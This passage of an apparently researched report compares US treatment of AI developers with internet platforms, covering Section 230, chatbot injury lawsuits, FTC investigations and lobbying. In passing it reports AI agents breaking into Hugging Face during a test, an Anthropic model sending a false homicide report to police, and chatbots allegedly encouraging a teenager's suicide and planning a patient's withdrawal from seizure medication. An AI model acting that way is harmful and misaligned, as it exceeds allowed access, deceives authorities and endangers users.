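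(The chatbot law requires, among other things, that operators have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.)

If we count only laws written with the dominant companies in mind, the states took about three years to act on AI developers and more than eleven to act on platforms. Taking the first two rows literally would misleadingly suggest that the states were slower with AI, because the legislators who passed the early privacy laws were not responding to Facebook, which did not exist when California passed its privacy-policy act.

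The third row is why that comparison needs caution. The Consumer Privacy Act let Californians see their data, have it deleted and stop companies from selling it, whereas SB 53 mostly makes developers describe and follow their own precautions. The closest AI equivalent to the privacy law would be a limit on which models a developer may release, and by that measure the delay is nearly four years and still growing.

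## Will AI developers get an equivalent of Section 230?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois let the state fine a developer, but they do not compensate people injured by a model, who have to sue under older law such as negligence, product liability or defamation. Section 230 usually blocked such suits against internet platforms. It probably protects AI developers less, at least for text that their models compose, but the courts have not settled the question and Congress could still create a new immunity.

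### How the platforms' immunity works

Congress passed Section 230 in response to two court decisions in New York. In 1991 a federal judge compared CompuServe, an early online service, to a newsstand, which is liable for a libel only if it knew or should have known about it. In 1995 a state judge compared CompuServe's rival Prodigy to a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints, because Prodigy removed offensive posts from its message boards. A service that moderated its boards therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that didn't. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden drafted Section 230 to reverse the Prodigy ruling.

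The ban on treating a service as publisher or speaker covers only "information provided by another information content provider". Such a provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, an overview written for Congress, list the three questions that courts ask:

1. Does the defendant provide or use an "interactive computer service"? (Almost any website counts.)
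2. Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information?
3. Did someone else provide that information?

The immunity applies only if all three answers are yes. Otherwise, the case can go on, though the plaintiff still has to prove it.

Courts read the rule broadly from the start. In April 1995 an anonymous prankster on an America Online (AOL) message board advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts. Within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but more posts appeared. He sued, arguing that AOL was at least a distributor, like a bookshop, and so became liable once it knew about the posts.

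In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected the argument that an online service could be liable as a distributor once it received a complaint. He wrote that Section 230 bars suits over a "publisher's traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish or withdraw something, and he regarded a distributor as one kind of publisher. He also feared that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 1998, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, and other courts adopted Wilkinson's reading.

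Section 230 could also be read more narrowly. Rozenshtein points out in *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* that the Prodigy judge treated publishers and distributors differently, so Congress may have meant to protect services only from the stricter liability that publishers face. The same 1996 act made it a crime to send indecent material to children, so it is hard to believe that Congress mainly wanted to keep government away from the internet.

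The immunity also took effect early in a case. Zeran lost "on the pleadings", meaning the court assumed his factual claims were true and still ruled for AOL. He never reached discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Brannon and Holmes cite a study of federal decisions up to September 2009 that found courts had resolved almost all Section 230 disputes before trial. The platforms therefore seldom had to show a jury what they knew about the harm their services caused.

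### Whose words are a chatbot's?

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from the group. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and he sued OpenAI for defamation.

OpenAI runs a service that many people reach through its servers, and a defamation claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, so the answer to the first two questions is yes. But OpenAI would have difficulty showing that someone else provided the information. The journalist had not made the accusation, and nothing suggests that it appeared in the model's training data. Since a company loses the immunity if it is responsible even "in part" for creating the content, Section 230 should not cover the model's answer.

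The argument for immunity starts from how a language model works. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes a commentator who calls ChatGPT "entirely driven by third-party input", because it writes only when a user prompts it and draws on text that other people wrote. Two trial courts have held that Section 230 covers a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, and a language model also works by predicting likely words. But those courts reasoned that a suggestion showed only that other people had linked the plaintiff's name with certain terms, and nobody had linked Walters with embezzlement.

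Cox and Wyden have both said that Section 230, which they wrote, should not protect generative AI. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not cover text that AI composes. The Supreme Court decided the case on another ground and did not interpret Section 230.

Section 230 is harder to apply to summaries. Suppose a blogger writes that a café owner "may have" underpaid her staff, and a chatbot summarises the post for someone who asks about the café. Many courts ask whether the defendant "materially contributed" to whatever made the content unlawful. An appeals court used that approach to protect Google after a search result wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a child-indecency case, because Google had only trimmed and reformatted other people's text. The chatbot's developer would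 have a similar defence if the summary kept the words "may have". If the summary left them out, the developer's own system would have turned a suspicion into an accusation, and the defence should fail.

Some errors fall between the two. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because an AI summary in its Bing search engine mixed facts about him with facts about a man with a similar name, who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each fact was true of one of the men, and the alleged libel came from combining them. A judge sent the dispute to arbitration, so the court did not rule on Section 230. Such cases may become more common, since people now use chatbots as "quasi search engines", as Gray and Block put it in *Beyond the Search Bar*.

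Whether developers *should* have immunity is a separate question. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Jess Miers, who says it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them. But negligence law already protects a company that took reasonable care. Immunity would let the company win without having to show that it took such care. That would save a careful start-up from a ruinous legal bill, but it would also let a careless developer avoid pretrial discovery.

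The better argument for immunity is Wilkinson's worry that liability would lead to deletion. A developer that had to pay for every false sentence might make its model refuse to discuss named people or medical questions. But a developer has more control over its model's answers than AOL had over its subscribers' posts. Although it cannot check each answer before a user sees it, it trains and tests the model and can change how it behaves.

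### How design claims got past Section 230

People suing social media companies eventually found a way around Section 230 immunity by challenging how the companies designed their products rather than what other users posted. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said encouraged teenagers to drive too fast. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because Snap could have met its duty to design a safe product without monitoring or changing what its users posted.

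Lawyers for thousands of young people then used the same reasoning against features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In October 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the judge overseeing the California state cases, let their negligence claims proceed. A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, ruled feature by feature. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 barred others, including one about infinite scroll. She reasoned that a platform could fix infinite scroll only by publishing less of what its users post. The boundary between design and publishing therefore remains unclear, despite the plaintiffs' success.

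In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a young woman who said her addiction to their platforms had caused depression and anxiety. It ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026). The judge later refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and both companies have appealed.

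Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but more than 3,300 similar suits are waiting in California's state courts. No second individual case has reached a verdict. Snap, the last remaining defendant in the next trial, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). Settling also spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents out of court, so the companies now pay for some of the privacy they used to get free when cases were dismissed early.

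The states have won far more. A New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations by Meta in a case about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, and at $5,000 each the penalty came to $375 million. A judge added $567 million to repair the harm. In August Meta settled with nearly all the other states for up to $18 billion over ten years, of which $5 billion depends on its rivals reaching similar agreements. In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about data privacy, although that case concerned Meta's own statements, which Section 230 has never covered. Meta has said it will appeal both New Mexico verdicts.

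### What courts have done with AI cases

In May 2025 a Georgia judge granted OpenAI summary judgment in Walters's case under ordinary defamation law, without the immunity that had defeated Zeran's. She found, among other things, that ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had shown neither fault nor damage.

The most important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on its Character.AI service. The company relied mainly on the First Amendment in its defense. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product-liability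 claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not invoked Section 230, which he took as a kind of admission that the defence probably fails for chatbots. The decision may also have been tactical, because a company that describes a chatbot's answers as its own protected expression can't easily say that someone else provided them.

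OpenAI has been less willing to give up the defence. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in a San Francisco court in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods with him. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, said Adam had broken its terms of use, and listed Section 230 among its defences. Lawyers often list defences they never argue, so its inclusion does not show that OpenAI expects to win on that ground.

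Other families have since filed similar claims about GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used, and California's courts are handling the claims together. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, joined these families in autumn 2026. They allege that the model planned Wan's withdrawal from a seizure drug over about 25 days. Their argument about design draws on OpenAI's published rules for its models, which treat a refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm limit that users cannot override, but give less weight to the guidance on medical advice. The family says this proves the company knew how to build a firm limit. OpenAI had not yet answered the suit in court, but said it had discontinued the model.

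States are using the design argument too. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Its claims include defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that the state objects to a memory feature that was on by default and to the lack of an age check for free users. The state also alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety evaluation to one week to beat a Google launch. On 14 October eight more state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those that Meta had just settled.

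OpenAI's main reply to the design argument is that ChatGPT is not a product. It argued this in October in lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, adding that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information it supplied (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

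If judges accept that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, the plaintiffs can't rely on strict liability, under which a company can be liable for a defect even if it took care. They could still allege negligence, but they would have to show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty and that its conduct, as well as the gunman's, caused their injuries. These obstacles are serious, especially when a chatbot has only repeated facts available in a library, but other defendants benefit from them too. Even if AI developers never get immunity, they might end up paying for little of the harm their models contribute to.

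### Bills to deny immunity and bills to grant it

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would remove the immunity whenever a claim involves a service's "use or provision" of generative AI. That December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote, and Ted Cruz objected. The wording is too broad. As companies build AI into nearly everything, a comment reposted by Digital Scholarship points out, the exception could remove protection from nearly every internet company. If a social network's software suggested a headline, the network might become liable for a libel that the user wrote without AI. A narrower bill could deny immunity only for content that the AI produced.

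The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced in September 2025 with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would go further. It would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the issue OpenAI is now contesting in Florida. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue developers in federal court over defective design or failure to warn. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could keep stronger protections.

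Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a limited immunity in the RISE Act of June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil suits over errors when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used its system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish how it tested the model, the model's known limits and the instructions governing its behaviour, and keep that information up to date. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud. The idea is that a trained professional can check the output and already answers to the client for mistakes. The immunity would not have covered the defendants in *Garcia* or *Raine*, because the teenagers in those cases were using the chatbots on their own.

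The proposal closest to a general liability shield for frontier developers was Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026. It would have protected a developer from liability if its model contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in property damage, provided that the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. SB 315, the frontier law that Illinois did enact, normally leaves injured people free to sue for negligence.

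The one respectable argument for SB 3444 was that a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay, and that this risk might deter investment in useful technology. Congress accepted similar reasoning for nuclear power in 1957, when it passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act limits what a nuclear operator owes after an accident, but it also requires operators to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund for victims. The Illinois bill required developers only to publish reports, which they would mostly have done anyway.

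Congress has passed none of the three federal bills. Most of the proposals since 2023 would either confirm that developers are liable or limit their liability only if they meet certain conditions, whereas Section 230 protected platforms with almost no conditions.

### Is preemption a new Section 230?

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks the immunity could come by another route, a planned federal bill to preempt state AI laws. In *A New Section 230*, Carson (2025) called the bill "version 2.0 of Section 230". No one had yet published it, so it is best to check his claim against the proposals that did appear.

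Regulation sets requirements for companies in advance, and officials enforce them. A lawsuit lets an injured person claim compensation afterwards, usually under general rules that judges developed long before AI. Section 230 overrides both state regulations and the state law behind such lawsuits where they would make a service liable for other people's content.

| Measure | Would it displace state AI regulation? | Would it stop injured people from suing? |
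|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Yes, over other people's content | Yes, over other people's content |
| Ten-year ban, House version (2025) | Yes, almost all of it | Mostly no, because it exempted general laws |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (2026) | Yes, on catastrophic risk | Not directly, because it keeps general laws |
| RISE Act (2025) | Not directly | Yes, over professional use, on conditions |
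| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | No | Yes, over the most severe harms, on conditions |

Carson's comparison fails for the preemption measures' direct effects. Megan Garcia could probably still have sued for negligence if either measure had been in force. Congress can remove states' power to regulate AI while still allowing such lawsuits, which is roughly what the sponsors proposed.

His argument about indirect effects is stronger. Some state AI laws, such as California's companion-chatbot law, create a right to sue, and a broad ban on state AI laws would end that right too. The FRONTIER Act would spare laws that protect minors, but the 2025 ban had no such exception. Safety rules also help people who sue under general law. In many states a plaintiff can use a company's breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, and published safety plans show what the company knew. Without those rules,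 a plaintiff has to establish what a careful AI developer would have done, which is difficult in an industry with few settled practices.

Federal rules can also displace lawsuits that Congress appeared to preserve. The federal car-safety statute stated that meeting a federal standard did not excuse a manufacturer from common-law liability. Yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a woman could not sue Honda for leaving out an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices. A frontier developer could similarly argue that Congress had left it to choose its own precautions. To prevent this, Congress would have to state that the act displaces no claim for damages, even one that a court thinks is in tension with federal policy.

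One part of the preemption campaign directly resembles Section 230. The White House recommended in its March 2026 framework that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. People could still sue if "penalising" covers only fines, but if it includes damages, the families of the Florida State victims might lose their claims before they saw any of OpenAI's records, much as Zeran lost his.

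## Is the FTC tougher on AI firms than it was on platforms?

The FTC can investigate an AI company without waiting for an injured person to sue. It began questioning OpenAI eight months after ChatGPT's release and has opened several more inquiries since. But in the platform era it won binding privacy orders against Google and Facebook, while by early November 2026 it had taken no formal action against OpenAI or Anthropic.

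### What the FTC can do to a company

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, if they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Unlike deception, unfairness does not depend on anyone having believed a false statement.

According to a public FTC memo (2025), the agency can send a company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that requires documents, written answers or testimony. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also make companies file reports for a general study that has no enforcement purpose. Companies must answer both, but neither is an accusation.

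If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, they can issue a complaint. The company often settles without admitting anything, by accepting a consent order whose duties usually last 20 years. It generally faces a fine only if it then breaks the order, though a first offence can bring one if it violates a more specific law, such as the one on children's online privacy, or one of the FTC's own trade rules. But in 1975 Congress made those rules slow to write by requiring hearings with limited rights of cross-examination.

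For decades, the FTC could ask a court to make a first offender repay its customers or give up its profits. The Supreme Court ended that in 2021 by ruling that the provision the agency relied on allowed only injunctions. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) calls the provision the FTC's "primary mechanism" for obtaining money for first violations. The remaining route is slower because the agency has to win an administrative case and then prove to a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC therefore has less power over first offenders than it had in the platform era, and if it collects no money from an AI developer, the reason may be inability rather than deference.

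### The privacy orders

In February 2010 Google launched a social network called Buzz inside Gmail. Its default settings could reveal to others the people a user emailed most often. The FTC charged Google with breaking its own privacy promises, and in October 2011 finalized a consent order that barred the company from misrepresenting how it protected personal information. Google paid no fine, but it had to set up a privacy programme and have an outsider assess it every two years.

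Facebook accepted a similar order in August 2012, also without a fine. The FTC had charged, among other things, that users who limited their posts to friends still exposed information to any app those friends used.

The FTC soon accused Google of breaking that order in the Safari case, which Google settled for $22.5 million in August 2012. Google had told Safari users that the browser's default block on most tracking cookies was enough to opt them out of its advertising cookie. The FTC (2012) alleged that Google used an exception in the setting to place a temporary cookie, which then let its other advertising cookies through. The penalty was the largest the FTC had ever obtained for breach of an order, but it equaled only about four hours of Google's revenue that year. One commissioner, Thomas Rosch, voted against the settlement because it allowed Google to deny liability.

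The Facebook order had a larger effect, but only after the platform era. Cambridge Analytica got most of its data through an app that collected information about its users' friends, the kind of access the FTC had complained about. When this became widely known in March 2018, the agency opened an investigation, and in July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue. The FTC approved the settlement 3–2, with the two Democratic commissioners objecting that it left Facebook's business model intact and protected its executives.

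The FTC could demand that money only because Facebook was already under an order, so the 2012 settlement mattered more than its terms suggested. The outside assessments worked less well. PwC, the accounting firm that carried them out, reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls had been effective over the previous two years, a period in which Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica held its users' data.

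### The cases the FTC did not bring

The FTC was more lenient on competition. When it investigated Google's search business, staff received more than nine million pages of documents and took sworn testimony from executives, according to the transcript of the FTC's *Google Press Conference* (2013). On 3 January 2013 the commissioners voted 5–0 to close the investigation.

Two years later *The Wall Street Journal* published parts of an internal memo from August 2012, which the agency had released by mistake. In it, the FTC's competition lawyers recommended suing Google over three practices:

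- copying content such as reviews from rival sites
- making it hard for advertisers to run the same campaign on other search engines
- signing contracts that discouraged websites from using rival search services

The lawyers advised against suing over the best-known complaint, that Google ranked its own services above those of rivals, so the memo does not show, as is often claimed, that the commissioners overruled their staff on everything. The agency's economists opposed a suit altogether. DW's *Google antitrust probe closed* (2013) reports that the chairman, Jon Leibowitz, said of a search-bias case that "the facts aren't there", which was in line with the staff's advice. The commissioners were deferential in how they handled the other three practices. For two of them, they accepted promises in a letter, which the FTC could not enforce as it could an order. Google promised nothing about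 the third, the contracts.

The FTC also let Facebook buy Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, when it only sent the companies a letter reminding them to keep WhatsApp's privacy promises. In December 2020 it sued to undo both purchases. It lost at trial in November 2025, when the judge found that it had not shown that Meta was a monopolist at that point, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. Waiting eight years made the FTC's case harder, because it had to prove that Meta was still dominant in a market that had changed.

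### Inquiries into AI developers, orders against small sellers

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about its data security and about false statements that ChatGPT made about real people. More than three years later, it had announced no case against OpenAI. By comparison, it issued a final order against Google 20 months after the company launched Buzz.

In January 2024 the FTC opened its next inquiry, into competition, and ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships. O'Brien (2024) reported in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* that FTC chair Lina Khan wanted to know whether these ties gave dominant firms undue influence or privileged access. A staff report in January 2025 described deals in which a developer had to spend much of the money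 it received on the investor's cloud services, and warned that this could make switching costly. The report did not require anyone to change a contract.

Khan's Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson, opened a third inquiry in September 2025. The FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and made money from the time users spent chatting. This was also a Section 6(b) study rather than an enforcement case, though its findings could inform a later one.

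The FTC has won most of its AI orders against much smaller companies. In September 2024 it announced a sweep called Operation AI Comply against five of them. According to the law firm Reed Smith, three of the five cases involved deceptive business opportunities. A fourth case was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC continued this approach under Ferguson. In 2025 it obtained an order against Workado, which had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. The FTC said that testing showed the tool was 53 percent accurate on general writing.

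These cases protect people from fraud, but AI features in them mainly as a sales pitch. The FTC could win dozens of them without questioning how a frontier developer trains, tests or releases a model. They show that the FTC has not exempted AI from ordinary consumer law, but they are poor evidence that it is tough on the AI counterparts of Google and Facebook.

### Why the FTC withdrew the Rytr order

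The fifth company in the sweep was Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. In 2024 Rytr agreed to stop offering the assistant's feature for drafting customer reviews. The FTC cancelled that agreement on 22 December 2025. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that this was the agency's first action under the instruction in Trump's AI Action Plan to review past orders.

The commissioners gave legal reasons in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. They listed three situations in which a supplier can be responsible for a customer's deception: the supplier provides the deceptive marketing itself, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to deceive. They concluded that Rytr fitted none of these. An honest customer could use the tool for a first draft, and although some users had generated hundreds or thousands of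 reviews, the complaint did not allege that any false review had been published.

The FTC's Democratic majority in 2024 had a reasonable reply. It had alleged that Rytr's software added specific details the user never supplied, so a few typed words could produce a review of an experience nobody had had. It is hard to think of an honest reason to generate thousands of such reviews. Still, the lack of any published fake review was a real weakness in a case about injury to consumers.

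The White House prompted the review, but the published reasoning for the reversal looks more like officials using their own judgement than like deference. Ferguson had made the main legal argument in a dissent in September 2024, before Trump's election. Critics could easily cite the commissioners' statement that the order "unduly burdens AI innovation" as evidence of pure deregulation, but the commissioners reached that conclusion because they had found no violation. They did not claim that a sound order should give way to innovation, and they promised to keep acting against companies that use AI to deceive.

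The reasoning also doesn't cover every harm a frontier developer can cause. It protects a company whose customer *might* misuse a tool with legitimate uses, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, no customer was involved.

### The investigation of 2026

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the White House Accord, that it was investigating leading AI developers. Ferguson had started the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, which cites Reuters. The attack therefore did not prompt the inquiry, at least not by itself. The investigation also covers METR, which had examined the attack.

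On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that they cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators may compare the companies' safety claims to customers with their records, which would be a first step toward a deception case.

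On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). By 4 November the agency had not set a public date for the testimony or announced any action against either developer, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

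Ferguson told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems used in the summer's break-ins were carrying out instructions, not acting on their own, Infobae reports. If he is right, a developer facing an unfairness case could hardly blame unpredictable behaviour by its system. But the direct victims were organisations, which would be an obstacle for the FTC, as it would in a deception case. The agency would have to show that consumers, such as people whose data those organisations held, suffered substantial harm or were likely to.

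It is too early to read the lack of a case as leniency, because the Cambridge Analytica investigation took 16 months and the current one began only this summer. Long demands and sworn testimony do not show that the FTC will be tough either, since it used both on Google before closing the search inquiry without an order. But the current investigation has already had some effect. The FTC normally keeps its investigations secret, and by confirming this one it gave investors a reason to worry. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

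The most likely penalty for a first violation is an order without a fine. Such an order would let the FTC seek fines from OpenAI or Anthropic if they broke it, as the 2011 order did with Google. Google and Meta are still under their privacy orders, so the agency could already seek fines from them for a false privacy claim about an AI product. It has no such order against the two developers it has publicly named.

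### A commission the president controls

In the platform era the FTC normally had five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, and a president could remove them only for cause. Commissioners from both parties agreed to close the Google search inquiry. The decision was therefore the commission's own and is only indirect evidence of what the Obama White House wanted.

Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, writing that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority regarded the agency's rulemaking, adjudication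 and lawsuits as executive power, which the president must be able to control. By late October the only voting commissioners were two Republicans, Ferguson and Mark Meador. Ferguson also helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force.

The FTC's actions on AI, including the investigation and July's proposed statement against some state AI laws, are now good evidence of the president's own policy. Presidential control could make the agency stricter, more lenient, or strict only with companies the president dislikes. Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon, told investors that it expected to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. But the evidence is weaker than Curi suggests, because OpenAI received its demand for documents on the same day as Anthropic, and Anthropic had itself given investigators reason to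 look into it when it disclosed in October that one of its models had sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police.

The loss of the minority commissioners also makes leniency harder to detect. In his 2024 dissent, Ferguson publicly explained what he thought was wrong with the Rytr case, as the Democrats did when they dissented from the Facebook settlement in 2019. In 2013 Rosch, a Republican, voted with the others to close the search inquiry but complained publicly that settling by letter could suggest special treatment for powerful companies. If the FTC ended the current investigation in the same way, no commissioner from the other party would be there to object, and Meador could lose his job for objecting.

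## How do AI money and personnel in Washington compare with the platforms'?

Now that the president controls the FTC, it matters more who can influence the president. Critics of the technology industry say companies win light regulation by lobbying, funding election campaigns and getting sympathetic people into government. AI developers and their investors have done all three since 2023. They have spent far more on elections than Google or Facebook did, but they have also spent heavily against one another.

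### Lobbying at the same age

Companies that lobby the federal government must regularly report what they spend on it. Google first appears in these records in 2003, when it spent $80,000 on copyright policy, according to CNNMoney's *How Google plays the angles in Washington* (2010). Facebook filed its first report in the second quarter of 2009, and OpenAI and Anthropic followed in 2023. The table compares the four companies' lobbying spending at the same stage, in millions of 2025 dollars, adjusted with the consumer price index. The 2026 figures are unadjusted and cover only nine months.

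| Company | First year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.14 (2003) | 0.43 (2005) | 1.3 (2006) |
| Facebook | 0.3 (2009) | 1.9 (2011) | 5.4 (2012) |
| OpenAI | 0.27 (2023) | 3.0 (2025) | 3.7 (to September 2026) |
| Anthropic | 0.30 (2023) | 3.1 (2025) | 5.7 (to September 2026) |

The 2023 figures come from PowerMap (2026), a little-known website that compiles filings. But its numbers for OpenAI fit the three-year total of $5.01 million given by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. If OpenAI and Anthropic each spend as much in the last quarter of 2026 as in the third, OpenAI will roughly match Facebook's spending at the same age and Anthropic will be well above it. Google's spending started much more slowly than that of the other three.

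Google later outspent everyone else. By 2012 it was spending at least $16.5 million a year, or about $23 million in 2025 dollars, and MapLight, which tracked money in politics, puts its average for the next five years at about the same level. Facebook spent about $8.7 million in 2016, or $12 million in 2025 dollars. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic spends close to what Google did at the end of the platform era.

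The timing makes it hard to argue that lobbying won the platforms their freedom from regulation. When the FTC let Google buy DoubleClick in 2007, Google was just registering its first in-house lobbyists, according to Associated Press' *Google Registers In-House Lobbyist* (2007). Within days of the 2011 news that the FTC was investigating its search business, Google hired 12 more lobbying firms, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Google ‘Shell Game’ Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View*. MapLight sees this as the usual pattern, in which technology companies spend little on lobbying until regulators start investigating them. Lobbying may well have helped Google keep its freedom after 2011, but officials had adopted the policy of deference long before.

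The same objection applies to AI. When Trump signed his deregulatory order in January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had together spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in two years. Meta spent almost twice that in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

The platforms had to build their lobbying operations from nothing, but three of the largest frontier developers, Google, Meta and Microsoft, already had theirs when ChatGPT appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that six companies employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, and that 174 of them worked for Alphabet and Meta. A comparison limited to OpenAI and Anthropic therefore understates the industry's lobbying power.

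Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, reported spending $640,000 on lobbying in 2024. Estimates for 2025 range from $4.9 million, in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, to $6 million, in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia's spending is harder to compare with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because it uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code, while they use the one in the lobbying law.

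In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million in lobbying spending, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, for a total of $5.79 million. The widely repeated total of $7.5 million comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO. Nvidia's accounting method, which Infobae gives as the reason for the gap, would not change the sum of three published numbers. POGO may have counted some fees twice by adding amounts that outside lobbying firms report separately to company figures that already included them.

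### What the filings leave out

A filing gives a company's total spending, the issues it raised and the institutions it contacted. It does not divide the money between issues or record which side the company took. Anthropic's third-quarter filing, for example, covers chip export controls, children's online safety and who should pay for data centres' electricity. The totals therefore do not distinguish Anthropic's spending in support of stricter rules from Meta's spending against them.

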